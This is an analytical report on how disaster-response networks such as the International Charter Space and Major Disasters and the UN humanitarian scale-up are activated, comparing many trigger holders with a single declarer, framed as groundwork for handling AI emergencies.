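# Low-threshold activation in international disaster cooperation, and what it implies for AI emergencies

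## What activating an emergency network involves

International disaster cooperation runs largely on standing networks of states, agencies or charities that agree in advance what each will contribute when disaster strikes. The networks differ considerably in who can start a response. Under the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters, an agreement dating from 2000, 17 space agencies supply free satellite images after floods, earthquakes and similar events, and nearly a hundred registered bodies around the world can each ask for them. In the UN-led humanitarian system, one official decides whether a crisis warrants mobilising the whole system.

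Disaster agencies have years of experience both with letting any of many bodies start a joint response to a cross-border emergency and with letting only one do so. The choice matters for artificial intelligence too, because no single authority governs it. States, regional bodies, companies and testing institutes each oversee a part of it, and a failure that begins in one company's systems could reach other countries before any government understands what is happening. Disasters are an imperfect guide, because an AI emergency, unlike a flood, might look like an ordinary software fault in its first hours. But disaster networks have written rules and a record of using them, which gives the comparison a solid basis.

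### The five parts of an activation

Activating an emergency network starts its agreed response. Activation has five parts, which the network's designers can set separately, although people tend to argue about it as a single question of whether raising the alarm should be easy or hard. An office fire alarm and a national state of emergency are near opposite extremes on most of the five parts.

The trigger holder is a person or body whose request or decision can start an activation. For a fire alarm, that is anyone within reach of it. For a state of emergency, it is usually a president or cabinet. The trigger holder may not be the first to notice the trouble. A river engineer may know days ahead that a dam will fail and still have no power to declare an emergency.

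The threshold is how serious an event must be, or how much proof is needed, before activation is allowed. A fire alarm has a low threshold on both counts, since a smell of smoke is enough proof and a fire in a wastepaper basket is serious enough. Laws on states of emergency commonly require a grave threat, and ministers will want evidence of it. But a threshold can be high for seriousness and low for proof. Police clear a building after a bomb threat on almost no proof, because the event would be so bad if real. A threshold can also concern the kind of event or its timing. According to UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters*, a guide from the UN's programme for space-based disaster information, the Charter accepts requests only for fast-onset disasters, and only up to ten days after the event.

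Screening covers any check between a request and the response, such as confirming identity, eligibility or need. In many buildings, breaking the glass on a fire alarm sounds the bell without any check, though a monitoring company may telephone before the fire brigade sends an engine. A cabinet considering a state of emergency will normally take legal advice first. A parliamentary vote held after the emergency powers have come into use counts as review rather than screening. The kind of check affects how quickly the response can begin, since an operator can confirm a caller's identity in minutes, while establishing how many people need help can take days.

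Activation can also impose obligations and restrictions on other people. When a fire alarm rings, the people in the building must leave and the fire brigade must turn out. A state of emergency can release money, let officials requisition property and restrict the movement of people who had no say in the decision. How much activation demands of others affects how many people a network can allow to trigger it. A building can let anyone raise the alarm if a mistake means only ten minutes on the pavement, but few people would want a thousand officials to be able to suspend civil liberties.

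Deactivation, the formal end of an activation, can happen in two ways. Either someone decides that the emergency is over, as when a fire officer resets the panel, or a time limit expires, as when a state of emergency lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Both occur in disaster networks. Charter activations typically close within 30 days, by which time users have the information that satellites can provide, according to the Charter's *Voices from the Ground*. The UN-led mobilisation expires automatically after six months at most, unless its leaders grant a single three-month extension.

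### Distributed triggering and the single declarer

Under distributed triggering, any one of many trigger holders can start the response. A council of fifty states that must vote before anything happens has no distributed trigger, because no state on it can start the response alone. A single declarer is one office that alone can declare the emergency, usually after taking advice. It remains a single declarer even if dozens of organisations advise it. Counting the bodies that could each start the response without another's consent distinguishes the two arrangements.

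Both arrangements can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an activation for an event that did not warrant it. A missed emergency is an event that warranted activation but got none, or got it too late. Late activation counts as a miss because a response that arrives after the people trapped under rubble have died fails them much as no response would. With many trigger holders, one that is distracted, afraid of embarrassment or responsible for the emergency cannot prevent activation just by staying silent. But each can also trigger the network by mistake, so more trigger holders should mean fewer missed emergencies and more false alarms. How many more false alarms depends heavily on the screening.

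Deciding afterwards which events were false alarms is harder than the definition suggests. In 2024 the Charter received a request for a storm heading towards the Dominican Republic, according to the Charter's *Annual Report 2024*. The storm then changed course, and the request never became an activation. If the satellites had already started work, a strict count might have included the event as a false alarm, even though the request was sensible given the forecast at the time. Anyone comparing networks by their errors has to say whether they judge that an event "warranted" activation by what people knew then or by what happened later.

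The number of trigger holders is separate from the height of the threshold, though the two are often confused. Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency handle, but the threshold is fairly high because the railway fines those who do so without good cause. A head teacher who closes the school at the first forecast of snow is a single trigger holder with a very low threshold.

### Two common misreadings

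The space agencies in the Charter mainly supply satellite data. Requests for that data come from authorised users, which are usually national disaster agencies. The Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025) puts the number of these users at 98, from 87 countries, and they can trigger activations without being "fully fledged Charter members". Some of the heaviest users have no satellites in the Charter. UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis centre, triggered 22 activations in 2024, about 26% of the total, according to the Charter's *Global Reach*.

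The mistake has a historical basis. Before 2013, the authorised users were typically disaster authorities from the member agencies' own countries, so membership and access were closely linked. The members then opened the scheme to disaster authorities everywhere under a policy called Universal Access. Member agencies can still act first, as an exception to the ordinary route through the users. The Charter's founding document, the *Text of the Charter* (2000), leaves them free to intervene on their own initiative.

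According to the Charter's *Charter Activation Process*, an operator on duty around the clock confirms who is calling and whether the request form is complete before passing a request on. Of the 89 requests in 2024, 85 became activations. Three of the others were withdrawn, two of them after mistakes by the requester, and the operators merged the fourth with another request about the same storm. On these figures, the screening rejected no requests. That fits a check on the caller and the paperwork better than a judgment about how bad the disaster was, but it may also mean that users know the rules and seldom make requests that don't qualify. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

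The UN-led system is meant to decide quickly whether to activate, but its threshold is high. Its system-wide mobilisation, formally called the scale-up, is a time-limited effort by the main humanitarian organisations for one crisis. The rules come from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which brings together the leaders of UN agencies and other large relief organisations. *Protocol 1. Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation* (2018) requires a decision within 48 hours of the event, but reserves the scale-up for exceptional cases, which these leaders judge on five criteria, including scale and urgency. Lists of quick-trigger mechanisms sometimes include the scale-up, which can give the mistaken impression that its threshold is low.

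The Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN official who chairs the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), makes the final decision on a scale-up after consulting the committee's members and seeking consensus. The head of any organisation on the committee may ask the Coordinator to call a meeting. This is probably the closest the system comes to a shared trigger, but the meeting may end in a decision not to activate. Disease outbreaks come under separate rules, IASC's *Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation for Infectious Disease Events*, which make the World Health Organization's Director-General responsible for notifying the Coordinator of serious events. For all other emergencies, the decision clearly rests with a single official, which makes the scale-up a useful contrast to the Charter.

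Only the Coordinator can launch the collective effort, but individual agencies can go ahead if the Coordinator refuses. Each organisation on the committee decides independently whether to activate its own emergency procedures, as IASC (2024) notes in a paper on lessons from the mechanism. The 2018 protocol also assumes that relief work in the country has already begun while the leaders deliberate.

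### What a low threshold does not promise

A low threshold makes it easy to ask for help, but what happens next depends on the other parts of the activation. In many countries, for example, the threshold for calling an ambulance is about as low as it could be, since anyone can call at any hour without evidence. A trained call handler then screens calls strictly by need, deciding whether to send an ambulance and how fast it should come.

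The Charter is easy to trigger and screens requests lightly, but it limits what its members commit to. Member agencies task their satellites if they can meet the request. The founding text binds them to "best endeavours", and requesting bodies must confirm that they will take no legal action if the service causes them loss or is never delivered. The Charter's public page, *What is the Charter?*, says only that a requester "may receive" satellite maps after a successful activation. A disaster agency could therefore follow every step, have its request accepted and still receive little it can use, because of cloud or because no suitable satellite passed over in time.

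The scale-up commits its members to much more. Activation automatically sets off steps with deadlines, including deploying a senior coordinator within 72 hours of the onset of the crisis and releasing emergency funds on a "no regrets" basis, meaning that the money goes out before anyone can be sure how much is needed. The Charter and the scale-up suggest that the more an activation demands of others, the fewer bodies can start it. Two cases cannot establish this pattern, but it is what one would expect if members agree to easy triggers mainly because they remain free to do less than the requester hoped. Anyone who proposes a low-threshold alarm for a new kind of emergency should say what the people who hear it would have to do.

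### Polycentric regimes

The choice between many triggers and one declarer looks different where nobody is in charge. Political scientists call such arrangements polycentric, meaning that several independent centres of decision share governance. Vincent Ostrom developed the idea in 1961 with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren to describe American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts overlapped in ways that critics thought chaotic. In a passage that Nordman quotes, they wrote of "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". They argued that such centres could still behave as a coherent system if they took one another into account, made contracts and had some central mechanism for resolving conflicts.

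"Polycentric" is a stronger word than "decentralised". As Allen (2013) explains, the centre of a decentralised system has delegated some of its authority and could presumably take it back. In a polycentric system, no centre ever held that authority.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and long-time collaborator and the winner of a 2009 Nobel prize in economics, tested the idea on police forces in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across their range of measures. In 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found two departments duplicating a service for the same residents. A finding especially relevant to alarms is that efficiency was higher where many departments did the direct work of policing, and also higher where only a few producers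 ran support services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. The best number of centres therefore differed from one function to another within the same city.

This evidence undercuts the assumption that shared governance must have shared triggers. But it comes from routine policing in American suburbs, which is very different from an international emergency, and it doesn't show that many triggers work better than one. The Charter roughly follows the pattern that Ostrom found in the police. Its members are independent agencies that take turns leading it for six months at a time, and its users around the world all call the same operator. The organisations behind the scale-up are also largely independent of one another, and they have settled on a single declarer.

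States and other bodies that share the governance of AI could choose whether to have a single declarer of emergencies. If they had one, its authority would come from the members, who could take it back, which is the reverse of the situation Allen describes. Members of the Charter already have a simple form of this right, since any of them may leave the agreement on 180 days' notice.

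## The International Charter on satellite images for disasters

### Origins and membership

In the mid-1990s, engineers who worked with Earth observation satellites began to ask whether images meant for environmental work could also help after disasters. The images were coarse, with a resolution of about 10 to 20 metres, but a satellite could photograph any point on the globe quickly. In October 1998, Hurricane Mitch killed more than 11,000 people in Central America. According to the Charter's *Genesis of the Charter*, the French space agency (CNES) and the European Space Agency (ESA) received a request to help assess the damage and quickly supplied optical and radar images of the flooded areas.

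The two agencies proposed a permanent version of this arrangement in July 1999 at UNISPACE III, a UN conference on outer space in Vienna. The Canadian Space Agency signed on 20 October 2000, and the Charter began operating on 1 November. Its first activation, for a landslide in Slovenia, came the same month, according to CNES's *Charte Internationale « Espace et Catastrophes Majeures »*.

The parties to the Charter are space agencies and satellite operators, not states. The founding text resembles a treaty in places, with articles on accession and entry into force, but cooperation under it is voluntary and no money passes between the members. The text includes no penalty for an agency that contributes little and no procedure for settling disputes. An October 2026 Korea Times article, *Korea space agency joins int'l satellite alliance for global disaster relief*, describes the partnership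 as non-binding.

Members mostly commit staff and satellite time. Under the Charter's *Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016), each must sit on the board and the secretariat, run a desk that takes orders for images, and manage the activations its own country's user requests. Charter orders take priority over a member's other satellite work, except when the satellite's safety is at stake. But members need not buy new equipment or take on extra costs, and they may still help disaster victims outside the Charter.

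The Charter has 17 members, the newest of which joined in 2018. Two are American, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the US Geological Survey (USGS). The others include Russia's Roscosmos and agencies from China, India, Japan, South Korea, Venezuela, Europe, Canada, Argentina, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The members keep cooperating even though several of their governments are on bad terms. A team from CNES, ESA, the German space agency, Europe's weather satellite organisation and Roscosmos wrote the Charter's *Annual Report 2024* while Russia was at war with Ukraine.

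The modest terms probably help, because each agency keeps control of its own satellites and rival members have no say over them. Admitting newcomers is harder, since accession needs the members' unanimous approval. The Charter's slides, *The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters"* (2021), listed Belarus as a member "in progress". Five years later the Charter still has 17 members, although a Belarusian satellite was among those available to it in 2024.

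Satellite operators can contribute to the Charter without joining it. Maxar, Planet, ICEYE and other companies supply data as third parties, and so does Peru's space agency. American commercial satellites provided 16,269 of the 28,359 images that the Charter delivered in 2024, about 57%. The members warn against reading much into such counts, because one radar image taken through cloud may be more useful than hundreds of cloudy photographs.

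### From a phone call to a map

A flood in New Zealand in July 2025 shows how many organisations one request can involve. Heavy rain had damaged about 800 homes in the Nelson Tasman region and left more than 3,000 people without electricity. The National Emergency Management Agency, New Zealand's authorised user, activated the Charter on 12 July, according to the Charter's *Authorized User Success Stories*.

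An authorised user calls a confidential telephone number and completes a request form giving the time and type of disaster, the coordinates of the affected area and a contact. The on-duty operator checks the request and passes it to the emergency on-call officer, a post that member agencies fill in rotation. The officer works out which satellites with suitable instruments can capture images of the area soonest, using scenarios the members have written in advance for each type of disaster. Radar suits floods because it works through cloud, while high-resolution optical images are better for showing damage to roads and buildings.

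The officer sends the plan to the member agencies. According to the *Charter Activation Process*, they task their satellites only "if it is possible to meet the request". Participation varies. India's space agency, for example, supported 48 of the 85 activations in 2024.

The Charter's executive secretariat appoints a volunteer project manager for each activation. In the New Zealand case this was Land Information New Zealand, a government mapping agency. The French company ACRI-ST acted as its deputy because New Zealand had never activated the Charter for a disaster at home. The project manager agrees on the areas of interest with the user, orders more images if the disaster spreads, and passes the data to specialists who turn it into maps. For Nelson Tasman the maps came from ACRI-ST, from SERTIT, a mapping service at the University of Strasbourg, and from the Mohammed Bin Rashid Space Centre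 in the United Arab Emirates. Some used radar data to show the extent of the water, and others showed damage that analysts had identified by eye.

The maps go to the end user, which may not be the body that made the request. In January 2024, UNOSAT requested images of flooding in the Marshall Islands on behalf of the International Organization for Migration.

In 2024 the Charter's staff turned a call into orders for images within two hours on average. Two cases took much longer, including an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago, where the user had marked out a very large area and then could not be reached by telephone. Images of the disaster itself arrived within six hours in 13 of the 85 activations and within a day in another 15. The first finished map arrived within a day in only ten activations, and the most common wait was about four days. These figures may make the Charter look faster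 than it is, because project managers often leave the delivery time blank.

The Charter's public estimate is more favourable. According to *Voices from the Ground*, the first information about a crisis can take one to two days to reach the end user. The Canadian Space Agency has reported much faster delivery, with the first image taken after the event arriving within two hours in 90% of the 63 activations in a recent year. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 record. Perhaps the Canadian figure measures the time from when an agency had the image, or counts images that the Charter's software fetches automatically. The software searches a European archive as soon as a request comes in, which is why the first image of any kind came from the Sentinel-2 satellites in 77 of the 85 activations in 2024. Many of those images predate the disaster.

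Making the map seems to be the quick part. ICube-SERTIT, the Strasbourg service, says it takes less than six hours after receiving the crisis images. Most of a four-day wait is therefore probably spent waiting for a suitable satellite to pass, for the sky to clear or for someone to choose among the images, which may number more than a thousand. Four days is late for finding people under collapsed buildings, but it is less of a problem in a flood that lasts weeks, when responders need to know which bridges they can still use.

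The project manager closes the activation, usually within a month, and nobody has to declare that the disaster is over. The manager should then file a report within 45 days, but often misses the deadline, usually because users are slow to return a questionnaire on how useful the maps were.

### Who may ask

Under the Charter's founding text, the authorities of a country hit by a disaster were to request images through a rescue or security body in a member's country, or through a cooperating organisation that worked with such a body. Since 2010 the Charter has sorted requests into four routes. An authorised user can ask for its own country. It can also ask for another country with which it cooperates on disaster relief. Two UN bodies can ask on behalf of UN agencies and national authorities, and the Asian Disaster Reduction Centre can ask on behalf of the members of a regional network called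 Sentinel Asia. The table, taken from the 2024 annual report, shows activations by route in selected years.

| Year | User for its own country | User for another country | UN body | Sentinel Asia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| 2010 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 51 |
| 2012 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 40 |
| 2018 | 19 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 33 |
| 2024 | 41 | 2 | 26 | 16 | 85 |

According to UN-SPIDER's *UNOOSA as a Cooperating Body to the International Charter Space*, the UN has been able to request activations since 1 July 2003, when the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs became a cooperating body. UNOSAT, part of the UN's training and research institute, has the same right and uses it far more. The Office makes requests mainly on behalf of countries that have no authorised user of their own, and then encourages them to register. About 25 national authorities have become authorised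 users with the Office's help, according to the Charter's *Global Reach*.

Sentinel Asia is a satellite-mapping network for disasters in Asia and the Pacific, with 108 organisations from 30 countries and regions at the end of 2024. Its members send requests to the network first, and the Asian Disaster Reduction Centre, which has had the right to submit requests to the Charter since 2009, passes some of them on. In 2024 the network handled 88 activations of its own and escalated 16 to the Charter. Several of its countries now have authorised users and could go straight to the Charter, but the two networks use different satellites, and Sentinel Asia also supplies project managers and map-makers for the cases it escalates.

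The members announced Universal Access, the policy of admitting disaster authorities from any country, in September 2012. The Charter's *Charter Universal Access* requires the applicant to be the national disaster management authority or its delegate, and to be able to download and use maps and to make and follow up requests in English. The members review the application and the Charter's board approves it in writing. The new user then signs a document on procedures and goes through a simulated activation, after which it has a permanent right to request activations.

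Australia was the first to join this way, in 2013. In March 2016 there were 58 authorised users from 51 countries, according to slides from UN-SPIDER. The latest published total, from September 2025, is 107 users in 96 countries. The total is probably a little higher now, because the Charter's *Strengthening Global Disaster Response* mentions Libya and Kyrgyzstan among recent additions, and neither was among the new users named in September. The 2026 article on New Zealand gives the number admitted through Universal Access as 58.

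Registering a national body has not ended the need for intermediaries. Between 2012 and 2024, requests through the UN and Sentinel Asia rose from 12 to 42, almost half of the 2024 total. Requests by a country's own user grew more slowly, though they more than doubled, and requests through a foreign user fell from 11 to two, both by New Zealand for its Pacific neighbours. The table therefore only partly supports the members' view that the disappearance of requests for other countries proves Universal Access has worked.

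The Charter covered 17 of the 50 deadliest disasters of 2024. The country's own authorised user made the request in only four of them (Chile, India, Spain and Brazil), while UNOSAT made it in seven and Sentinel Asia in six. UNOSAT's seven included Kenya, Sudan and Ethiopia, although all three had authorised users by then. The annual report does not explain why. The national body may have been overwhelmed, or it may have left the request to UN staff already working in the country. In either case, a second body entitled to make the request did so when the national one did not.

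### What the Charter will not cover

According to UN-SPIDER, the Charter covers only fast-onset disasters and sets a ten-day limit on requests. The fast-onset rule excludes droughts. The members reason that other satellite programmes can monitor a drought, since nobody needs the images within hours. The Charter also excludes acts of war and refugee crises.

The war exclusion covers only disasters caused by war, so the Charter can still respond to other disasters in war zones. In November 2024, during the war in Gaza, it accepted a request from UNOSAT for flooding there. Sudan had two flood activations that year, during its civil war. A dam that failed because fighting had kept engineers away would be a harder case, and the published rules don't settle such cases.

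Users can also request images before a disaster strikes. The founding text defines a crisis as including the time immediately before a disaster, and lets members plan satellite passes in anticipation. According to USGS's *Activation Process*, the form used by the American authorised user asks for the date of the event "or expected onset". In 2024, a user made a request for the Dominican Republic while a storm was still at sea.

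The threshold for seriousness is vague. A disaster must involve "great distress" with loss of life or large-scale damage to property, but the Charter sets no minimum number of deaths or damaged homes. Under the founding text, a crisis exists primarily where the affected country and one of the bodies entitled to make requests identify one, so the requester largely judges whether its own event qualifies. According to UN-SPIDER, however, members may reject a request if they judge that other efforts would suit the disaster better.

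The members do not appear to have used this power in 2024. Earlier years are less clear, but the Charter numbers calls and activations separately, which gives a hint. A call about a storm in Mozambique in December 2024 was number 1067, and the activation that followed was number 936. The difference is about 130, of which only four arose in 2024. If the Charter has always numbered its calls consecutively, roughly one call in eight before 2024 did not lead to its own activation, compared with about one in 22 that year.

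Some of the missing calls will have been duplicates or errors, and others may have been tests or refusals. The 2024 report accounts only for its own year, and the Charter's public archive, *Charter Activations*, lists only activations. An outsider can look up every flood request the Charter has accepted since 2000, but has no comparable list of the requests it refused.

### The record since 2000

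The Charter had 11 activations in 2001, its first full year, and 45 in 2007. Over the next twelve years, the annual total ranged from 32 to 51 with little trend. There were 55 activations in 2020, 49 in 2021, 51 in 2022, 63 in 2023 and 85 in 2024. The 1,000th activation came on 3 November 2025, according to the Charter's *1,000 activations for the International Charter*. That implies 59 in the first ten months of 2025, which is below the pace of 2024.

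The International Astronautical Federation put the total at more than 1,035 activations in over 146 countries when it gave the Charter its annual award in July 2026 (IAF, 2026). Another recent article by the Charter gives the total as "over 1,100". The larger number may be a count of calls, which would fit the gap in the numbering, or it may just be imprecise.

Weather-related disasters have accounted for about four-fifths of activations since 2000. In 2024, floods made up 48% of the 85 activations and storms 24%, with landslides, wildfires and oil spills well behind. Two were for earthquakes.

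Thirty-four of the 2024 activations were in Asia, 24 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 15 in Africa, six in Europe, four in Oceania and two in North America. Europe's figure is low because the European Union runs its own mapping service, Copernicus, which responded to 89 emergencies that year.

The Charter covers a small share of all disasters. *Global Reach* counts 393 natural disasters in 2024 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and puts the Charter's share at 9.6%. The percentage is uncertain because the *24th Annual Report of the Charter*, a web summary of the annual report, gives 550 disasters from the same database. The 17 deadliest disasters that the Charter covered accounted for more than half of all reported deaths.

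The other 33 of the 50 deadliest had no activation, even though the list leaves out droughts and extreme temperatures. They include disasters in Niger, Pakistan, Tanzania and Uganda, which all have authorised users but had no activations that year. These are not necessarily missed emergencies, since the authorities may have had images from elsewhere, or the disaster may have been a landslide in one village reachable by road. Still, a low threshold and a 24-hour telephone line do not guarantee that an authorised user will call.

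The Charter covered 17 of the 50 deadliest disasters of 2024, and all 17 were among the 30 deadliest. In their annual report, the members treat this as evidence that users normally activate the Charter only for major disasters. The evidence is weak, because it concerns only 17 of the year's 85 activations. Since 2007 the Charter has averaged about 46 activations a year, 15 of them for the 50 deadliest disasters. Nearly all the growth in 2024 therefore came from events outside the deadliest 50. Some of those were serious in other ways, such as the year's six oil spills, and one typhoon could produce several activations. But the typical activation is probably for a less severe event than before.

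Satellite images can also show less damage than the requester feared. The Charter's 1,000th activation followed a magnitude 6.3 earthquake near Mazar-e Sharif in Afghanistan, for which early reports gave 20 deaths and 400 injuries. UNOSAT requested images to support search and rescue, but they showed little visible damage. The Charter argues that such a result is still useful. That seems right, since rescue teams can go elsewhere, and a deadly earthquake surely justified the request.

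These assessments come from the agencies that run the Charter, and their evidence that it is useful consists mostly of questionnaires and testimony from satisfied users. A Brazilian official, for instance, described using the maps to plan a series of expeditions to look for flood survivors. A Russian official said that a helicopter gives the local picture and a satellite the large-scale one. Both remarks are plausible, but neither measures how much the maps helped. An independent evaluation would compare what responders did with the maps against what they would have done without them, and would record when each decision was made. The closest published evidence is the delivery times, which don't reflect well on the Charter.

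### Haiti in 2010 and duplicate requests

Haiti had no authorised user when an earthquake devastated Port-au-Prince on 12 January 2010, so any request had to come from a country that cooperated with Haiti on relief or from one of the UN bodies. Many governments were sending rescuers, and the UN already had a large mission there. Several bodies asked the Charter for images separately, and the Charter treated their requests as one activation. Haiti gained an authorised user only in 2020, through Universal Access.

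With a single activation, one project manager deals with all the requesters, and the agencies avoid photographing the same streets twice for different governments. The first valid request starts the response, but later requests can add details, such as a port or road that matters to a particular relief team.

When a storm hit Mozambique and then Malawi in December 2024, the operators received a call for each country and merged them. A second call that year about flooding in Bolivia was a mistaken duplicate and was withdrawn. But Typhoon Yagi in September 2024 led to three separate activations, for Vietnam, Myanmar and Thailand. Sentinel Asia requested two of them and UNOSAT the third. The published cases don't show a firm rule for when a storm that crosses a border counts once or several times, which is one more reason to treat the yearly totals as approximate.

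Haiti is also reassuring about distributed triggering in at least one respect. When many bodies can raise an alarm, each may assume that another already has, but that did not happen in 2010. A duplicate request takes the Charter little more than a telephone call to handle, so nobody had reason to check with the others before asking. The assumption is more dangerous for smaller disasters, which attract less attention, and it may explain why the Charter was not activated for deadly disasters in four countries in 2024.

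### Why abuse appears rare

There is no sign in the 2024 record that anyone abused the Charter, although more than a hundred bodies can call on it at any hour for free. Users could abuse it by requesting images of trivial events, avoiding payment for routine mapping, or seeking pictures of a neighbour's territory. The few requests that went wrong that year look like honest mistakes.

Vetting probably helps to keep out impostors. The users are government agencies and established international bodies, which sign the procedures and practise them before they can make requests. The number of users rose by more than two-thirds between 2016 and early 2025, and mistakes were still rare, so expansion doesn't seem to have weakened the process. Vetting explains less well why users show restraint once admitted. Their status is permanent, and almost half of all requests now come through intermediaries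 acting for organisations that the Charter has not vetted.

The nature of the service may matter more. A user receives maps of one area for a few weeks, must use them only for purposes agreed with the secretariat, and must report afterwards on what it did. The Charter usually publishes the maps, so they are a poor source of secrets. A false claim would also soon come to light, because the Charter responds to a request by photographing the place, a check that few other alarm systems have.

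Members may tolerate easy triggers because the Charter places no obligation on them, but this gives users no reason to hold back. Unnecessary requests also burden members, who keep staff on call day and night and displace other work on their satellites to fill Charter orders. In 2016 the guidelines for applicants gave an estimate of about 40 activations a year, or three to four requests a month. There were 13 in September 2024.

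Asking for satellite images carries little stigma, because it does not bring foreign soldiers or aid workers into a country or suggest that its government has lost control. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Spain and South Korea all had activations in 2024. Low stigma makes it easier to ask, which should reduce missed emergencies, but by itself it would also encourage unnecessary requests. Activating the UN-led scale-up, by contrast, means that the whole humanitarian system judges a crisis exceptional.

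Abuse may also appear rare because the rules make it hard to define. A user that requests images of a modest flood breaks no rule, since users largely decide for themselves whether a disaster is major. The growth in activations outside the deadliest disasters could reflect better awareness of the Charter, worse weather or a gradual loosening of what users consider serious, and the published figures don't show which. Members can respond by declining to task their satellites. An agency that is busy or finds a request unconvincing can leave the work to others without explicitly refusing. Some of the screening that the on-duty operator doesn't do may therefore happen later, at the agencies' order desks. The published figures don't show how often this happens, because they don't distinguish between a satellite that was in the wrong place and an agency that preferred not to help.

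## The UN's system-wide humanitarian scale-up

About a hundred bodies can activate the Charter with a telephone call, but only the Emergency Relief Coordinator can declare a UN-led scale-up. The Coordinator is a UN Under-Secretary-General who also heads the Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). Tom Fletcher, who has held the post since 2024, declared a scale-up in June 2026 for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

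### The committee and its chair

According to Global Issues' *Post-war order facing 'greatest test since its creation'* (2025), the UN General Assembly set up the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) in the early 1990s as a forum for coordinating humanitarian aid, and the Coordinator chairs it. Its members include UN bodies such as UNICEF and the World Food Programme, and large international charities also take part. Each organisation has its own mandate, budget and governing body, so the Coordinator leads them without the power to give them orders.

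The heads of these organisations, known as the principals, advise on whether to declare a scale-up. Before they meet, they receive recommendations from a group of emergency directors, who run the organisations' crisis operations. The group represents about 20 members, partners and observers, and OCHA chairs it (IASC, 2024). OCHA also compiles the first assessment of the crisis. Having the Coordinator's own staff do both jobs before the Coordinator decides should save time, but a scale-up may be less likely if OCHA underrates the crisis, even though any of the principals can ask for a meeting.

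In the affected country, a Humanitarian Coordinator leads a team of agency heads. The coordinator is often also the UN's Resident Coordinator, whose ordinary job is development work with the government. Agencies organise their aid in clusters, each with a lead agency and covering one need, such as food or shelter. A scale-up mostly adds people, money and authority to this existing structure.

The scale-up does not cover refugee emergencies, which UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, leads under its own model. In a single war, people who flee within their own country can come under a scale-up, while those who cross the border come under UNHCR.

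### Why the committee replaced Level 3

The committee created the first version of the mechanism in 2012, after the 2010 Haiti earthquake and Pakistan floods. It was called Level 3, or L3, which is also what most agencies call the highest grade on their own emergency scales. It was meant to get experienced staff quickly to disasters that strike with little warning.

Six of the seven L3 activations were for conflicts. The first, for Syria, began in January 2013 and lasted 72 months. Only the activation for the typhoon that hit the Philippines in November 2013 fitted the original purpose, and it ended after three months. Four L3s were active at the same time for most of the period from August 2014 to May 2016.

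*IASC System-Wide Scale-Up Mechanism* (Tyler and Gorgeu, 2024) describes how the meaning of the L3 label changed. Agencies had planned on six months, but extensions became normal. People began to read an L3 as a sign that one crisis mattered more than another, and some saw it as a fundraising tool. Ending an L3 then seemed to announce that the crisis was no longer critical, so few wanted to do it. As the number of active L3s grew, agencies also had less spare capacity to send to each.

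The replacement, which the principals endorsed in November 2018, still left the declaration to one official but allowed only one three-month extension. It also states that an activation doesn't rank the severity of a crisis or mean that donors should fund it first. Some people involved in the revision discussed a companion protocol for sustaining the extra capacity after a scale-up ended, but the committee never produced one.

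### From first assessment to declaration

Under IASC's 2018 protocol, the timeline starts with the event or, in a crisis that worsens gradually, when officials recognise "a dramatic deterioration". OCHA gives the Coordinator an initial assessment within 24 hours. The assessment draws on news reports, national statistics, contingency plans and a report from the UN team in the country, and records whether the agencies are recommending that their own organisations activate emergency procedures.

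The emergency directors then have 24 hours to meet and agree on recommendations, including who should lead the response in the country. Within 48 hours of the onset, the Coordinator convenes the principals and presents the recommendations on a "no objections" basis, meaning they stand unless a principal objects. If the principals cannot agree, the Coordinator decides.

A fuller Situation Analysis is not due until 72 hours after the onset, a day after the decision, and a detailed assessment of needs in each sector follows within two weeks. The Coordinator therefore has to judge on roughly one day's evidence whether a crisis is exceptional, so activation requires a very serious crisis but fairly little proof of how serious it is.

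The affected government has no veto. The Coordinator informs its leaders while the decision is pending and explains the decision afterwards, but does not have to wait for them to declare an emergency. Governments can still slow a scale-up, as in Ethiopia, where visa problems delayed staff arrivals.

After the decision, the Coordinator emails the principals and sends notes to the UN Secretary-General and the country team. The protocol describes the scale-up as an internal designation "not intended for public advocacy or publicity". The committee nevertheless announced the Ukraine activation of 5 March 2022 on its website, in *System-wide Scale-Up protocols activated for the Ukraine response* (IASC, 2022), which repeated that the designation was internal.

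That activation came nine days after Russia's full-scale invasion. The declaration for Ethiopia came in April 2021, about five months after war broke out in Tigray, and the one for Sudan came on 29 August 2023, about four and a half months after fighting began in Khartoum. These dates do not necessarily break the 48-hour rule, because in a worsening crisis the 48 hours start only when officials recognise the deterioration. Such a deadline does little to prevent delay, since the people it is meant to hurry also decide when it starts.

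In several crises, UN agencies activated their own emergency procedures before the committee acted. Even so, on a strict count Sudan would be a missed emergency, because the war was large from its first week and the declaration came months later.

### The five criteria

The Coordinator weighs five criteria. Scale is the number of people a crisis affects or could affect, including as a share of the population, and the size of the area. Urgency covers displacement, death rates and whether people can reach life-saving help. Complexity covers the difficulties of working there, such as poor access, danger to aid workers, the presence of many organisations and the risk that aid becomes politicised. Capacity is the people, expertise and leadership already available from local or international bodies. The last criterion is the risk of failing to deliver enough help to those who need it. The protocol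 lists signs of this risk, such as worsening hunger, civil unrest and human rights violations.

The criteria have no numerical thresholds, and the protocol doesn't specify how many a crisis must meet. Two of them, capacity and the risk of failure, concern the responders as much as the disaster. An earthquake in a country without strong rescue services might therefore qualify when a larger, deadlier one in a country with them does not.

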